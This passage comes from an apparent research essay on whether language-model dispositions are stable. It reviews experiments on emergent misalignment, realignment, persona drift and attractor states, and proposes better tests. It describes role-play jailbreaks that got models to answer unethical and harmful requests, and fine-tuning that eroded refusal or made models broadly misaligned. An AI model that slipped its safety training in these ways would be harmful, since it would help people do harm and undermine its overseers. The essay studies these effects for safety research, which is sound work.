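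The effect is small but detectable in real models. Sweeney trained four language models on pairs of text sources, such as code and legal documents, in both orders. Using the formula, Sweeney correctly matched two trained models to their training orders in 92% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The difference between the models faded with further training. It can be larger under AdamW, a common optimizer that keeps running averages of past gradients, because it is then proportional to η rather than η².

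Some order effect is therefore guaranteed. To demonstrate two stable states, an experimenter has to show that the difference persists when both models continue training under the same conditions.

### Two routes to the same setting

Pollanen used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. DPO makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, measured against a fixed reference model, usually the model before this training. A setting called β affects how far the model departs from the reference, and Pollanen treated β as the causal factor.

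Pollanen trained copies of Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, by two routes that both ended at β = 0.01. One group trained at 0.01 for 200 steps. The other trained at 0.02 for 200 steps and then at 0.01 for another 200. Pollanen ran both routes with five random seeds and scored the models on a few fixed questions. The score is the length-adjusted log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the incorrect answer, so a positive score means the model favors the correct one.

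| Test | 0.01 for 200 steps | 0.02 for 200, then 0.01 for 200 | p (paired t-test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic (3 questions) | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
| Output format (4 questions) | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Resisting false claims (2 questions) | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

A rank test, which makes fewer assumptions about the data, gives p = 0.0625 for logic. This is above the usual cutoff of 0.05, but it is the lowest value a two-sided rank test can give with five pairs (2/2⁵). The longer route gave the worse logic score with every seed, so the difference is probably real. The result for resisting false claims, the closest of the three to a disposition, is the least certain.

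It is much less clear that β caused the difference, because the second route had twice as much training and Pollanen did not train a group at 0.01 for 400 steps. Suppose training at 0.01 lowers a score from 0 towards a single resting value of −1, covering 63% of the remaining distance every 300 steps. The score would be −0.49 after 200 steps and −0.74 after 400, so the longer-trained model would look worse at the same β even without training at 0.02.

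According to Pollanen, the extra training makes the loss more striking, but this assumes that more preference training should help. When Pollanen trained separate copies of Mistral at 13 values of β, the format score tended to fall as the models learned the preferences better (r = −0.70). The relation for logic was weak and positive (r = 0.27). So the extra training could easily explain the format result, and it may or may not explain the logic result.

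By the ecologists' standard, this experiment compares two histories at one driver value. It would be a divergence test if both groups had kept training at β = 0.01 until their scores stopped changing. It isn't a hysteresis sweep, because β never rose and fell through a series of values, and no copy approached 0.01 from below.

### Does a higher β mean more pressure?

Pollanen calls a higher β stronger "alignment pressure" and concludes that too much of it does damage that lowering β cannot undo. This reverses the usual meaning. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) start from an objective that rewards good answers and subtracts β times the KL divergence from the reference model. A higher β therefore makes departures more expensive. The best policy under this objective is

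π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

where π_ref(y|x) is the probability the reference model gives answer y to prompt x, and r is the reward. Suppose one answer earns 0.05 more reward than another. At β = 0.02, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the better answer by e^2.5, or about 12. At β = 0.01, it multiplies them by e⁵, or about 148. On this definition, the longer route began with the model on a shorter leash and then loosened it.

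The other reading has some basis, because the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derive is multiplied by β, so with plain gradient descent a higher β makes the first steps larger. But Pollanen trained with AdamW, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradients and so cancels most of this factor. Two hundred steps may also be too few to approach the optimum, in which case neither reading fully describes what β did. Pollanen suggests that when β is above about 0.01, the pull of the reference model may dominate and restrict the updates, which fits the usual definition better than "pressure".

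The label doesn't affect whether the two routes ended in different places, but it does affect the explanation. If 0.02 was the gentler setting, it is hard to argue that excessive pressure hardened the model. Also, if the second half of the longer route used the already trained model as its new reference, the KL term would have held the model near its altered state, and the experimenter would have built the path dependence into the objective.

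### Divergent seeds and a smooth model

The same experiments offer some evidence on random divergence, in which identical copies end up in different states by chance. At β = 0.006, the logic scores of five Mistral runs had a variance of 0.016, compared with 0.0006 for LLaMA-2-7B. For resisting false claims, the variance was 0.783 for Mistral and 0.0003 for LLaMA-2-7B. Runs with the same settings could end with logic scores of opposite sign.

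A score of zero means only that the model favors neither answer, so a change of sign need not be a change of state. In the sweep of 13 values, which used a single seed, the logic scores between β = 0.008 and 0.02 all lay between −0.06 and +0.16. A variance of 0.016 is a standard deviation of 0.13, and a shift of even half that size could flip most of these signs. High variance across seeds is at most a warning sign of random divergence, which would require the runs to form two separate groups and stay in them as training continued.

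Variation between seeds also limits what one can conclude from a single run. Mistral scored +1.25 for resisting false claims after 200 steps at β = 0.01 in the sweep, but averaged −0.75 with the same number of steps and β in the two-route experiment.

Qwen-1.5-7B changed gradually over the same range of β. LLaMA-2-7B's logic scores stayed negative throughout, even when Pollanen also varied the learning rate by a factor of 20 at three values of β. The two-route experiment used only Mistral, and would have been more informative with Qwen included. If Qwen had shown the same gap between routes despite its smooth response, extra training would have become the likelier explanation for the gap in both models.

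### Good and bad advice in turn

Rao and colleagues came closer to the usual picture of hysteresis by reversing the training data. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on financial advice in three phases of about 700 steps each, ordered either bad-good-bad or good-bad-good. Each question had a safe answer and a risky one, so the questions stayed the same when the advice changed.

The misaligned model realigned within about 40 examples and then seemed immune to further bad advice, but this apparent immunity disappeared when the researchers matched the lengths of the safe and risky answers. Real immunity would have been stranger than ordinary hysteresis. The first phase had already shown that an aligned model becomes misaligned under this bad advice. If the realigned model had the same low rate of misalignment but stayed aligned under the same advice, the two models would have to differ in some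 way the rate doesn't measure, such as a lasting change in how the realigned model learned.

But the researchers had changed both the advice and the length of the answers. Once they matched the lengths, the unusually fast realignment largely disappeared along with the immunity. They saw similar trends with bad medical advice.

Rao and colleagues did not isolate the mechanism behind the effect of length. The model may have learned to associate long answers with safe advice and short ones with risky advice. If it then kept writing long answers to the eight test questions, the effects of further training on short risky answers might not show up in the test. This would resemble the GPT-4o model that behaved well on standard questions until a coding prompt preceded them. Grouping the answers by length would be a simple check.

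The corrected experiment suggests that misalignment is reversible in both directions, but like the other experiments that found easy reversals, it tested only entirely good and entirely bad data. Its misalignment rates are also rough, since Rao and colleagues report neither repeated seeds nor error bars, and the measured rate fluctuated a good deal within phases. The fluctuations were larger when the model started with good advice, but without repeated runs we can't tell whether the order caused the difference.

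### Relearning is faster the second time

Huang and colleagues tested whether a model with earlier training in good behavior relearns it faster than a model that behaves equally well now but lacks that training. They trained each model towards some behavior, reversed it with opposite data, and then trained it on the original data again. They did this for safe answers to harmful requests, emergent misalignment, and positive or negative film reviews, with 8,192 examples in each stage.

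Their comparison depends on starting the relearning from equal scores. For every run, they searched the reversal stage step by step for the point where the score had returned to its pre-experiment level. They accepted a difference of up to 0.5 percentage points for safety and sentiment, and up to 3 points for misalignment, which they measured with only 44 prompts. Models with more initial training then relearned faster in every setting, on average over three seeds. This also held for bad behavior, so a realigned model may need only a few steps of harmful training to become misaligned again.

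Their theory of driving and rebound forces explains how equal scores can hide different speeds. Imagine that an answer is a single token, and let S be the probability that this token is an aligned one. As before, a and b are the model's distributions over aligned and misaligned tokens, and p is the distribution in the training data. In the simplest case, where training on one token does not directly change the scores of others, a small step of size η changes S by

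ΔS = η S(1 − S) [(a − b)·p − S Σaᵢ² + (1 − S) Σbᵢ²]

The term with p is the driving force. It is large when the model's aligned tokens resemble those in the data. The other two terms in the brackets are the rebound force, which is stronger when the model's current behavior is narrow.

The sums of squares measure that narrowness. They equal 1 if all the probability is on one token and 0.1 if it is spread evenly over ten. For a model that is 90% aligned and spreads its misaligned answers evenly over four tokens, the rebound force is −0.9 + 0.025, or about −0.88, if it always refuses with the same token, but only −0.09 + 0.025, or about −0.07, if it spreads its refusals evenly over ten. This fits the earlier finding that models trained on a fixed refusal template lost their safety behavior faster.

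Huang and colleagues looked directly for traces of earlier training in Gemma-2-2B models whose scores had returned to the starting level. They measured how well these models still predicted the data from their first stage of training. The table shows the mean log-probability per token, averaged over three seeds. Values closer to zero mean better predictions, and the 0-step column shows results for the model before the experiment.

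| First-stage data | 0 steps | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | −1.38 | −1.15 | −1.11 | −1.07 | −1.04 |
| Misaligned advice | −2.33 | −2.16 | −2.19 | −2.10 | −2.14 |
| Positive film reviews | −2.99 | −2.88 | −2.87 | −2.87 | −2.86 |

The typical probability that the models assigned to a token in a safe answer rose from 25% to 35%, even though the models were no safer than at the start. If they had simply been pulled back to the pretrained distribution, as in the elasticity account, this increase would not have appeared.

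Part of the improvement may come from the reversal, which every model except the one at 0 steps had also gone through. The reversal used data on the same subjects (for safety, unsafe answers to the same kind of prompts), and that alone could make the first-stage data easier to predict. The rise from 128 to 1,024 steps is better evidence, although models with more initial training may also have needed a longer reversal. Testing a model trained only on the reversal data would show how much of the trace comes from familiarity with the subject.

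### Memory without a second state

Faster relearning shows that the weights have kept something from earlier training, but the formula above proves that a model can relearn faster without having a second stable state.

Suppose a model can begin its answer with any of 20 equally likely tokens, ten aligned and ten misaligned, so that S is 50%. We train it on one aligned token until that token's probability reaches 95%, then on one misaligned token until S falls back to 50%. The aligned token now holds about 75% of the aligned probability, up from 10% at the start. If we train on that token again, S at first rises 7.5 times as fast as it did the first time.

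But this model has exactly one stable state for each data mix. Its scores stop changing only when its probabilities match those in the data (π = p), and it approaches that point from any start. Earlier training affects how fast the model gets there but not where it ends up. If there were a second stable state, where the model ended up would depend on its earlier training.

A permanent trace is evidence of a basin only if the model returns to it after a push. A defender of basins could reply that real networks have billions of weights, so a trace might persist indefinitely and amount to a different state. The weights would differ, but if the model doesn't return to that state after a push, it is like a ball moved to another spot on a level table.

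A larger experiment has the same gap. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) trained copies of a 1-billion-parameter model on different text for the last 500 million tokens of pretraining, then gave them all the same instruction training. After that, the copies refused harmful requests at nearly the same rate. But during identical preference training, the refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points in copies whose pretraining ended with ordinary web text, and by 24.0 points in copies whose pretraining ended with safety-related text.

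Lu and colleagues also tested order with matched data and compute, which makes this the cleanest order comparison so far. Two groups of models trained on the same safety text and the same web text in opposite orders, with three seeds each. Averaged over three sets of harmful requests, refusal fell by 20.9 points when the safety text came last and by 35.9 points when it came first. This matters to developers because two models can pass the same tests and respond very differently to the next round of training. But when the safety text came first, the models then trained on another 500 million tokens, during which its effect could fade. The models were compared after a fixed amount of preference training, so the result is as consistent with a fading memory as with two stable states.

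### What real hysteresis looks like

Neural networks can have alternative stable states. In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) studied networks with only 170 weights that could learn two features of their data. They varied the strength of a penalty on large weights. Under a strong penalty, the network learns only one feature or none. Under a weaker penalty, learning both gives the lowest loss, but a network that already ignores a feature can keep ignoring it.

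The researchers weakened the penalty and compared networks with different histories under identical conditions. A network with random initial weights learned both features in about 10 epochs (passes through the data). A network that had trained under a strong penalty and learned only one feature went about 5,500 epochs before suddenly learning the other. One that had started with neither feature took more than 10,000. Noise from the random choice of training examples eventually carried each network over the barrier, as in the flickering systems described earlier.

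*Phase Transitions between Accuracy Regimes in L2 regularized Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports related evidence in two-layer networks. Networks that kept their weights as the L2 penalty rose stayed in the more accurate state at stronger penalties than networks trained from scratch at each value. Near the transition, only some of the networks trained from scratch reached that state.

The long plateau and sudden escape are useful for studying dispositions because they distinguish a trapped model from one that is merely lagging, which would keep drifting towards its resting point. Ersoy and Wiesner also found that the logarithm of the escape time rose in proportion to batch size divided by learning rate. Halving the learning rate roughly doubles a lag, but it squares the factor by which a barrier delays escape, so a factor of 500 would become 250,000. However, these were linear networks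 far simpler than any language model, and nobody has shown that barriers of this kind separate dispositions.

### A sweep that would meet the standard

The fine-tuning experiments each lack different parts of a convincing test.

| | Pollanen | Rao and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What differed | Earlier β | Earlier advice | Amount of earlier training | Order of pretraining text |
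| Equal training before the comparison | No | No | No | Yes |
| Trained on until differences settled | No | Not shown | No | No |
| Driver moved up and down in steps | No | No | No | No |
| Seeds | 5 | None reported | 3 | 3 |

A better experiment would train the same model throughout while raising the share of bad advice in its training data from 0% to 100% in steps, then lowering it again. Rao and colleagues' paired financial answers are a good basis for the data, provided the safe and risky versions have matching lengths. A pilot should set the size of the steps, because earlier results differ on what share of bad examples is needed to change behavior. Ouyang and colleagues report a dramatic loss of safety with only 10% incorrect answers, while the insecure code that OpenAI's researchers used had no visible effect until most examples were bad.

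The choice of model matters too. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found that only 2 of 12 open models consistently became broadly misaligned across seeds. A sweep of one of the other ten might show no hysteresis simply because there was no reliable change to reverse.

#### When has a model settled?

Ecologists wait for a full turnover of the organisms. A model has no generations, so the nearest equivalent is to keep training on each mix until behavior stops changing, then continue for several times as long as the change took. The experimenter should report the ratio of these two durations, as Schröder and colleagues did for life spans, and keep the learning rate constant.

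Training loss is a poor guide to when to move from one training mix to the next. Schreiber and Goldstein found that broad misalignment appeared late, after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task. An experimenter who switched as soon as the loss leveled off might do so just as the disposition began to change.

Even after behavior stops changing, it may still depend on the starting point merely because of the optimizer and training settings. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers from initial weights of different sizes. With plain gradient descent at a low learning rate, all of them fitted more than 99.5% of the training images, but their accuracy on new images ranged from 58.6% to 85.0%. Training for 5,000 epochs left this spread essentially unchanged. Adam, a close relative of AdamW, reduced a spread of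 26.5 points to 4.3, and a higher learning rate with a penalty on large weights reduced it to 0.3.

Accuracy in these networks varied gradually with the size of the initial weights, which suggests a flat surface rather than two basins. The same could happen with emergent misalignment, because the test questions are not in the training data. Once a model fits the mix of financial advice, further training may have little effect on what it tells a bored user. The experimenter should therefore also start copies from several intermediate rates of misalignment. The copies would separate into two groups if there are two basins, but stay spread out if the surface is flat.

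#### Separating direction from training time

When a sweep goes up and then down, the downward measurements all come from a model with more training than the upward ones. The cyanobacteria experiment had a similar problem, because the bacteria adapted to bright light during it. Half of the copies should therefore go down first and then up. If the gap between upward and downward measurements reflects only the amount of training, it will change sign in these copies.

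Other copies should train on a single fixed mix for as many steps as the whole sweep takes, and for some of them that mix should contain no bad advice. Wang and colleagues saw GPT-4o become slightly misaligned and incoherent after 5 to 10 steps of training on harmless human-written data, so the rate can change unintentionally.

A two-sided rank test cannot produce a p-value below 0.05 with fewer than six seeds. If the average gap between paired runs is as large as the standard deviation of those gaps, about ten seeds are needed for an 80% chance of detecting it.

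#### Slower sweeps

The decisive step is to repeat the sweep more slowly. *Cascade of phase transitions in the training of Energy-based models* (2024) moves an external field up and down in small increments and runs the loop at several speeds by allowing 10, 100, 1,000 or more updates at each value. These were sampling updates on models saved at three points during training, with the weights held fixed, but the same method works for training steps.

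Suppose a model has a single stable rate of misalignment for each fine-tuning mix, and each change of mix moves that rate by 10 percentage points. Let τ be the time the model takes to cover 63% of the distance to its new stable rate. If the experimenter holds each mix for τ, the model ends each step 5.8 points behind the stable rate in both directions, so the upward and downward curves are 11.6 points apart. Holding each mix for 2τ reduces the gap to 3.1 points, and 4τ reduces it to 0.4. If the model had two stable rates for the same mix, a gap would remain even with longer holds.

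Because training is noisy, a longer hold also gives a trapped model more chances to escape, so slower sweeps can narrow true hysteresis as well as lag. But hysteresis should narrow gradually, with individual runs jumping at different times after long plateaus, while lag disappears quickly and without jumps. A larger batch or a lower learning rate would help tell them apart, because it should prolong the plateaus far more than the lag.

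All this training would take a lot of compute for a large model, so it makes sense to begin with a smaller screen. The experimenter can run the earlier test with one aligned and one misaligned copy at perhaps ten mixes, much as Schmitt and colleagues did with turf and seaweed at five levels of grazing. The slow sweeps are worth running only around the mixes where the two copies do not converge.

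## Does a disposition return after a prompt pushes it?

Prompting a model takes much less work than fine-tuning it, but deleting the prompt doesn't test whether a disposition is stable. If an experimenter tells a model to play a villain and then deletes the instruction, the old behavior always comes back, however shallow the disposition, because the prompt never changed the model's weights.

### Deleting the prompt proves nothing

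A model with fixed weights always computes the same next-token probabilities from the same text. Deleting the villain prompt and everything written after it therefore restores the old behavior, whether the disposition is a stable basin or a shallow tendency.

A prompt can affect later turns only through text that is still in the context, including the model's replies to it. A useful test therefore keeps that text, stops pushing, and adds neutral turns, such as questions about recipes or train times. A return to the old behavior would be ambiguous, because it could come from the disposition or from the neutral turns diluting the push. After k pushing turns and n neutral ones, the push makes up k/(k + n) of the turns. For k = 5, the table compares this dilution with a model that moves 30% of the remaining way back to its old behavior every turn.

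| Neutral turns | Share of the conversation that is push | Displacement left at 30% loss per turn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 50% | 17% |
| 15 | 25% | 0.5% |
| 45 | 10% | almost none |

A model with a second stable state would stay displaced however many neutral turns followed.

The share of pushing text only roughly predicts how dilution affects the rate of misbehavior. Suppose the rate follows the S-shaped curve described earlier, with z = −4 when the conversation contains no pushing text and z = 4 when it contains nothing else. After 15 neutral turns z is −2, so the rate has fallen from 98% to 12% through dilution alone. If prompts instead work by adding evidence for a character, as in the belief account, truly neutral turns would not lower the rate at all. An experimenter therefore has to measure the effect of dilution separately.

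### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction in the activations that measures how far a model has moved from the Assistant, its usual helpful character. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. For every role, each model answered 240 questions under five prompts. They dropped the answers that did not play the role and averaged the activations over the rest. The axis is the model's average activation when it answers as itself, minus the average over the roles.

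Another AI model then played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 for each of four topics. The models stayed within the Assistant's normal range when they helped with code or writing, but drifted far from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. This drift matters for safety because when a model played a role for one turn and then received a harmful question, it tended to give more harmful answers the further its first answer lay from the Assistant (r = 0.39 to 0.52). The role also mattered, since "demon" gave more harmful answers than "angel" even though both lay about equally far from the Assistant.

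To find out what moves a model along the axis, Lu and colleagues turned each user message into a numerical summary of its meaning. These summaries explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the position of the model's next answer, but only 10% of the variance in how far it had moved since the previous one. They infer that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message and hardly on its previous position. If so, a push has almost no lasting effect, and a change of subject would bring the Assistant back within a turn. But the simulated users were reacting to the conversation, so a message late in a therapy session reflects the earlier turns. It could predict the model's position even if those turns had a lasting effect.

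One of their conversations comes closer to a test of recovery. It opened with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around safety training, which told Qwen to play a broker of insider information. Qwen then answered several unethical requests. When the user asked ordinary questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research, Qwen's activations moved back into the Assistant's range. In half of the repeated runs, it then refused to help obtain a fake passport. Lu and colleagues say this demonstrates "the presence of an Assistant attractor".

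However, the ordinary questions themselves pushed Qwen back toward the Assistant, since Lu and colleagues had found that requests for explanations and practical advice help keep models near it. The return was also incomplete. Qwen still did not refuse in half of the runs, whereas without a jailbreak the three models gave harmful answers to at most 4.5% of the harmful questions in the paper's main safety test. The role therefore seems to have influenced Qwen even after its position on the axis looked normal.

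Lu and colleagues could also stop the drift by limiting the activations, which they call activation capping. At each token, they replaced the activations h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where v is the axis, scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along it and τ is the lowest position allowed. With τ = 4, an activation at position 1 moves up to 4, and one at position 6 stays where it is. They capped eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Role-playing jailbreaks had worked 65% to 89% of the time across the three models. Capping cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability.

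This is good evidence that movement along the axis contributes to the harm, but not that a basin exists, because the experimenters supplied the restoring force at every token. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant. They show convincingly that models move away easily, but their evidence that anything pulls a model back comes mostly from the one conversation with Qwen.

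### Personas that fade while the prompt stays

A role set by a system prompt often weakens even though the prompt remains in the context. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reports that Kenneth Li and colleagues found significant drift within eight rounds, and that Yan and colleagues found that models eventually went back to their default ways of responding. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) followed three models over 100 turns. A cold persona became warmer in all of them, and a sarcastic one became less hostile, especially in the DeepSeek and GPT models.

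The usual explanation for this drift is that the model gives the system prompt less and less weight as it becomes a smaller part of the text. A pull towards the default could also explain it, since behavior drifts back while the prompt is still in place. Repeating the instruction every turn would help to separate the two explanations. If the persona still faded, the prompt's shrinking share of the text would be an unlikely cause.

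Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue more directly for a restoring force. In one of their tasks, models rewrote a passage for eight turns under fixed rules while the user made increasingly conflicting requests. At each turn they measured D, the KL divergence between a model's token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, which served as the reference. They then fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next:

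ΔD = a + bD

A negative b means that D tends to fall after a high value and rise after a low one. All six of their fits (three models, each with and without reminders of the goal) had a negative b.

A process with no memory gives the same result. If every D is an independent random draw, a high value usually precedes a lower one because most values are lower. The expected slope is then −1, and the line explains half of the variance in ΔD. Four of the six slopes lay between −0.96 and −1.25, and in two of the fits the line explained 49.4% of the variance. A displacement that faded gradually would give a slope between −1 and 0. With a slope of −0.3, for example, 70% of it would remain after each turn. One fit had a slope of −2.44, which, taken literally, would mean that D's swings grow every turn. The data suggest that drift stays bounded over short conversations, and reminders reduced the average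 divergence by 6% to 12% in simulated customer-service conversations. But a reminder is another push, so this reduction doesn't show what happens after the pushing stops.

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, offer something closer to a recovery rate. They recorded whether each answer in a conversation showed a given behavior, such as refusal, flattery or a factual error, and added two probabilities:

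S = P(present | present last turn) + P(absent | absent last turn)

S is 1 if the previous turn has no influence. If only the previous turn matters, S − 1 is the fraction of a displacement that carries over to the next turn. S averaged 1.31 across three open models and six datasets, and reached almost 1.6 for refusal. At the refusal value, about 7% of a displacement would remain after five turns.

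These figures overstate how much earlier turns affect the model, because the researchers placed similar questions next to each other. A run of harmful questions produces a run of refusals even if only the latest question affects each answer. When they shuffled the topics, most of the persistence disappeared. In a better-controlled test on Llama-3.1-8B, they held the question fixed and compared cases where the previous answer had or had not shown the behavior. S was only 1.03 to 1.20, so at most a fifth of the effect survived one turn. At that rate the effect would be nearly gone within two or three turns, although Simhi and colleagues describe conversational history as a trap. The test covered one small model and no deliberate push, so the effect of a long jailbreak may well last longer.

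### Memory that a developer adds

An agent can have a memory that its model lacks if a developer builds one around it. Subaharan (2026), in *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics*, gave a model with 7 billion parameters a mood that a separate program stored between turns. A word-list tool scored the sentiment of each exchange, the program updated the mood, and the prompt for the next reply included the result. The rule was

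u_{t+1} = μu_t + (1 − μ)(s_t − a_t)

a_{t+1} = a_t + u_{t+1}

where a is the mood, s the latest sentiment score, u the speed at which the mood is changing, and μ its inertia. In a scripted conversation of 25 turns, the user became hostile at turn 6 and conciliatory at turn 14. Subaharan measured hysteresis as the area between the falling and recovering parts of the mood curve.

| Stored mood | Loop area | Runs that recovered |
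|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 of 5 |
| μ = 0 | 4.36 | 5 of 5 |
| μ = 0.8 | 6.85 | 5 of 5 |
| μ = 0.95 | 21.19 | 0 of 5 |

The agent without a stored mood had zero hysteresis by construction because it carried nothing over between turns. Its score stayed near zero throughout, so there was no drop to recover from.

Adding inertia produced a large loop, but it did not produce a second stable state. Suppose the sentiment score stays constant. Writing d for the distance between mood and score, the two equations combine into

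d_{t+1} = 2μd_t − μd_{t−1}

The solutions are oscillations that shrink by a factor of √μ per turn, so for every μ below 1 the mood settles at the same value wherever it started. The amplitude halves in about 6 turns at μ = 0.8 and in about 27 turns at μ = 0.95. Only 12 turns remained once the user became friendly, so the slowest agent's mood did not have time to settle. This analysis ignores the mood's effect on the model's own wording, but it shows that the update rule alone can produce a wide loop with a single resting point. The user's friendly messages also pushed the mood up, so even the successful recoveries did not test whether the mood returns when the pushing merely stops.

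All four agents used the same model weights, so training did not cause the difference between them. Commercial assistants may also store notes, user profiles or summaries between turns. Anyone who finds path dependence in such a product has to switch these off before attributing it to the model's training.

### What survives a summary

Coding agents regularly replace a long context with a summary, which makes them a natural test of whether an effect depends on the original text. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, collected 57 long working sessions. At many points they copied the conversation, asked an unrelated question in the copy, and discarded the copy so the question could not affect the session. For example, a model might say it has no preferences in a new chat but name Python as its favorite programming language after hours of debugging. For comparison, they asked the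 same questions after meaningless filler of the same length and turn structure.

The researchers scored how closely each answer kept to the usual assistant style, from 0 to 3. In one long session run on 23 models, 17 models scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real work than after the filler. Across all sessions, the shift was already present at the first measurement and then declined slightly. Summarizing did not remove it. Across 169 summaries, the average change was −0.03 points, within the range they had set in advance as negligible.

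This persistence seems to come from having technical work in the context, which a summary still provides, and may not require any memory of the particular session. Text from an unrelated coding session shifted the answers by a similar amount, and so did a shuffled version of the real session. The main judge model found an average shift of 0.165 points across all sessions, but five judges disagreed even about its direction. A reminder of about 78 tokens restored the usual style in nearly all the models, though Ding and colleagues regard it as a general reset rather than a specific cure for drift.

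### Do different openings reach the same end?

When two copies of a model talk to each other without a task, no user is pushing them, so this is the closest a conversation comes to being undisturbed. Starting such conversations from very different openings tests whether the model's behavior converges or diverges.

The best-known case comes from Claude Opus 4. In its Claude 4 system card (2025), Anthropic reports running 200 open-ended conversations of 30 turns each between copies of the model. The conversations tended to move towards consciousness and spiritual themes, and some ended in short poetic lines and emoji. One contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and did not train for it intentionally. In Asterisk's interview *Claude Finds God* (2025), an Anthropic researcher recalls that essentially all the conversations went from consciousness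 to gratitude to bliss.

The system card's automated safety tests can serve as a divergence test, unlike the two hundred runs from similar open invitations. In the safety tests, Claude began with a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. About 13% of these conversations reached the same state within 50 turns, including one that had begun with plans for a criminal network. Very different conversations can therefore end in this state. The other 87% may have needed more time, settled into a different state, or had a tester who kept them on the subject.

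Later figures suggest these conversations end less uniformly than the first reports implied. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of a newer Anthropic system card, describes 200 conversations per model with varied opening instructions. Consciousness was the most common topic for Opus 4, but it was the main topic in only about 35% of conversations, compared with about 72% for Sonnet 4. Haiku 4.5 mostly talked about the conversation itself. A single topic label for a whole conversation can miss how it ended, so these percentages may understate the convergence.

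In the Alignment Forum post *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 given an open invitation ended up designing systems and procedures. They did much the same when told to talk about climbing, and ended by repeating a polished line about gym grades. When a system prompt forbade frameworks and protocols, a branching decision procedure still appeared by turn 22. But when the ban was combined with the climbing topic, all three runs stayed on climbing. GPT-5.2's disposition therefore returns after either instruction alone, but apparently not after both together. OLMo, an open model, had no clear end state.

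Bricknell (2026), in *Mapping LLM attractor states*, found the opposite pattern in DeepSeek-V3. Its conversations ended in five clusters, and the opening largely determined which one. This could mean that the model has several basins, or only that conversations stay on their subject. For example, about a fifth of the openings were close to pornographic, and one of the clusters was "sensual / embodied". One could test which explanation is right by pushing a conversation a little way out of its cluster and seeing whether it goes back.

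Ko and Geiping made a more systematic comparison by running debates between copies of the same model, using 20 topics as openings. Each model's debates ended in roughly the same region in repeated runs, and also when the copies had no side to defend. However, the analysis first subtracts the average for each topic, which removes any effect a topic has on all models, so it can't show that the opening stops mattering.

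Their separation score has a problem too. It divides the average squared distance between two models' endpoints by the spread W_A of the first model's own endpoints. That distance is the sum of both spreads and the squared gap between the centers, so the score equals

1 + (W_B + gap²)/W_A

Ko and Geiping treat scores above 1 as a sign of separate regions, but the score can never be below 1, and two identical clouds of points would score 2. Four of the eight models scored below 2. The differences in style are more convincing. Claude Haiku, for example, commented on the conversation itself about three times as much as the next-highest model.

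They also paired different models, which in effect pushes each model away from its usual end point. On a scale where 0 is a model's usual end point and 1 is its partner's, Claude Haiku moved 0.27 of the way on average and GPT-4.1 nano 0.67. Nobody then replaced the partner with a copy of the original model to see whether the original moved back, which would be a simple recovery test.

Some uses of "attractor" in this literature don't involve movement. *Identity as Attractor* (Vasilenko, 2026) found that rewordings of one agent's identity document produced more similar activations than documents describing other agents. Vasilenko correctly presents this as a claim about geometry, not dynamics.

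### A push-and-release test

None of these experiments pushes a model and then compares its behavior with that of an unpushed control given the same neutral messages, to measure recovery. Such a test needs four versions of each conversation.

| Version | Opening | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed | k turns that encourage the disposition | n neutral turns |
| Control | k harmless turns of the same length | The same n neutral turns |
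| Summarized | The pushing turns, replaced by a short summary | The same n neutral turns |
| Padded | The same k pushing turns | Unrelated documents of the same length, which the model does not answer |

The experimenter should write the neutral messages in advance, since a simulated user would react to the model's tone and prolong the push. Lu and colleagues reused fixed user messages when they tested capping, and the conversations still flowed reasonably well. To measure the disposition after each turn, the experimenter can question the model in a copy of the conversation and then discard the copy, as Ding and colleagues did.

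The gap between the pushed and control versions shows how much of the effect remains. The padded version shows how fast the effect fades through dilution alone, provided that a padded control rules out any effect of the documents themselves. If the pushed version recovers faster than the padded one, the model's own replies are helping it recover, whereas slower recovery means they are sustaining the pushed disposition. The summarized version shows whether the effect depends on the original wording. A different model should write the summary, because the pushed model might carry its disposition into the text.

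The neutral phase should last long enough to replace every turn the model sees, which is a version of the ecologists' turnover rule. This can happen only if old text drops out of the context. If the model sees only the latest 20 turns, for example, then after 20 neutral turns it no longer sees the push or any reply written during it. Any remaining gap must have passed from one reply to the next, and if it lasted through several more such turnovers, it would be good evidence of two stable states.

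Varying k from 1 to perhaps 16 would show whether the basin has an edge, as excluding spiders for short and long periods did in Schmitz's old field. The neutral messages should also vary, because two states may coexist under some of them and not others. Coding questions keep models so close to the Assistant persona that only one state may be possible, so open-ended conversation is a more promising place to look for a second.

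When the rates are near 50%, a test needs about 390 conversations per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 10 percentage points. Asking more questions in fewer conversations is no substitute, because all the answers in a conversation share the same history.

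## Does a disposition recover when its activations are pushed?

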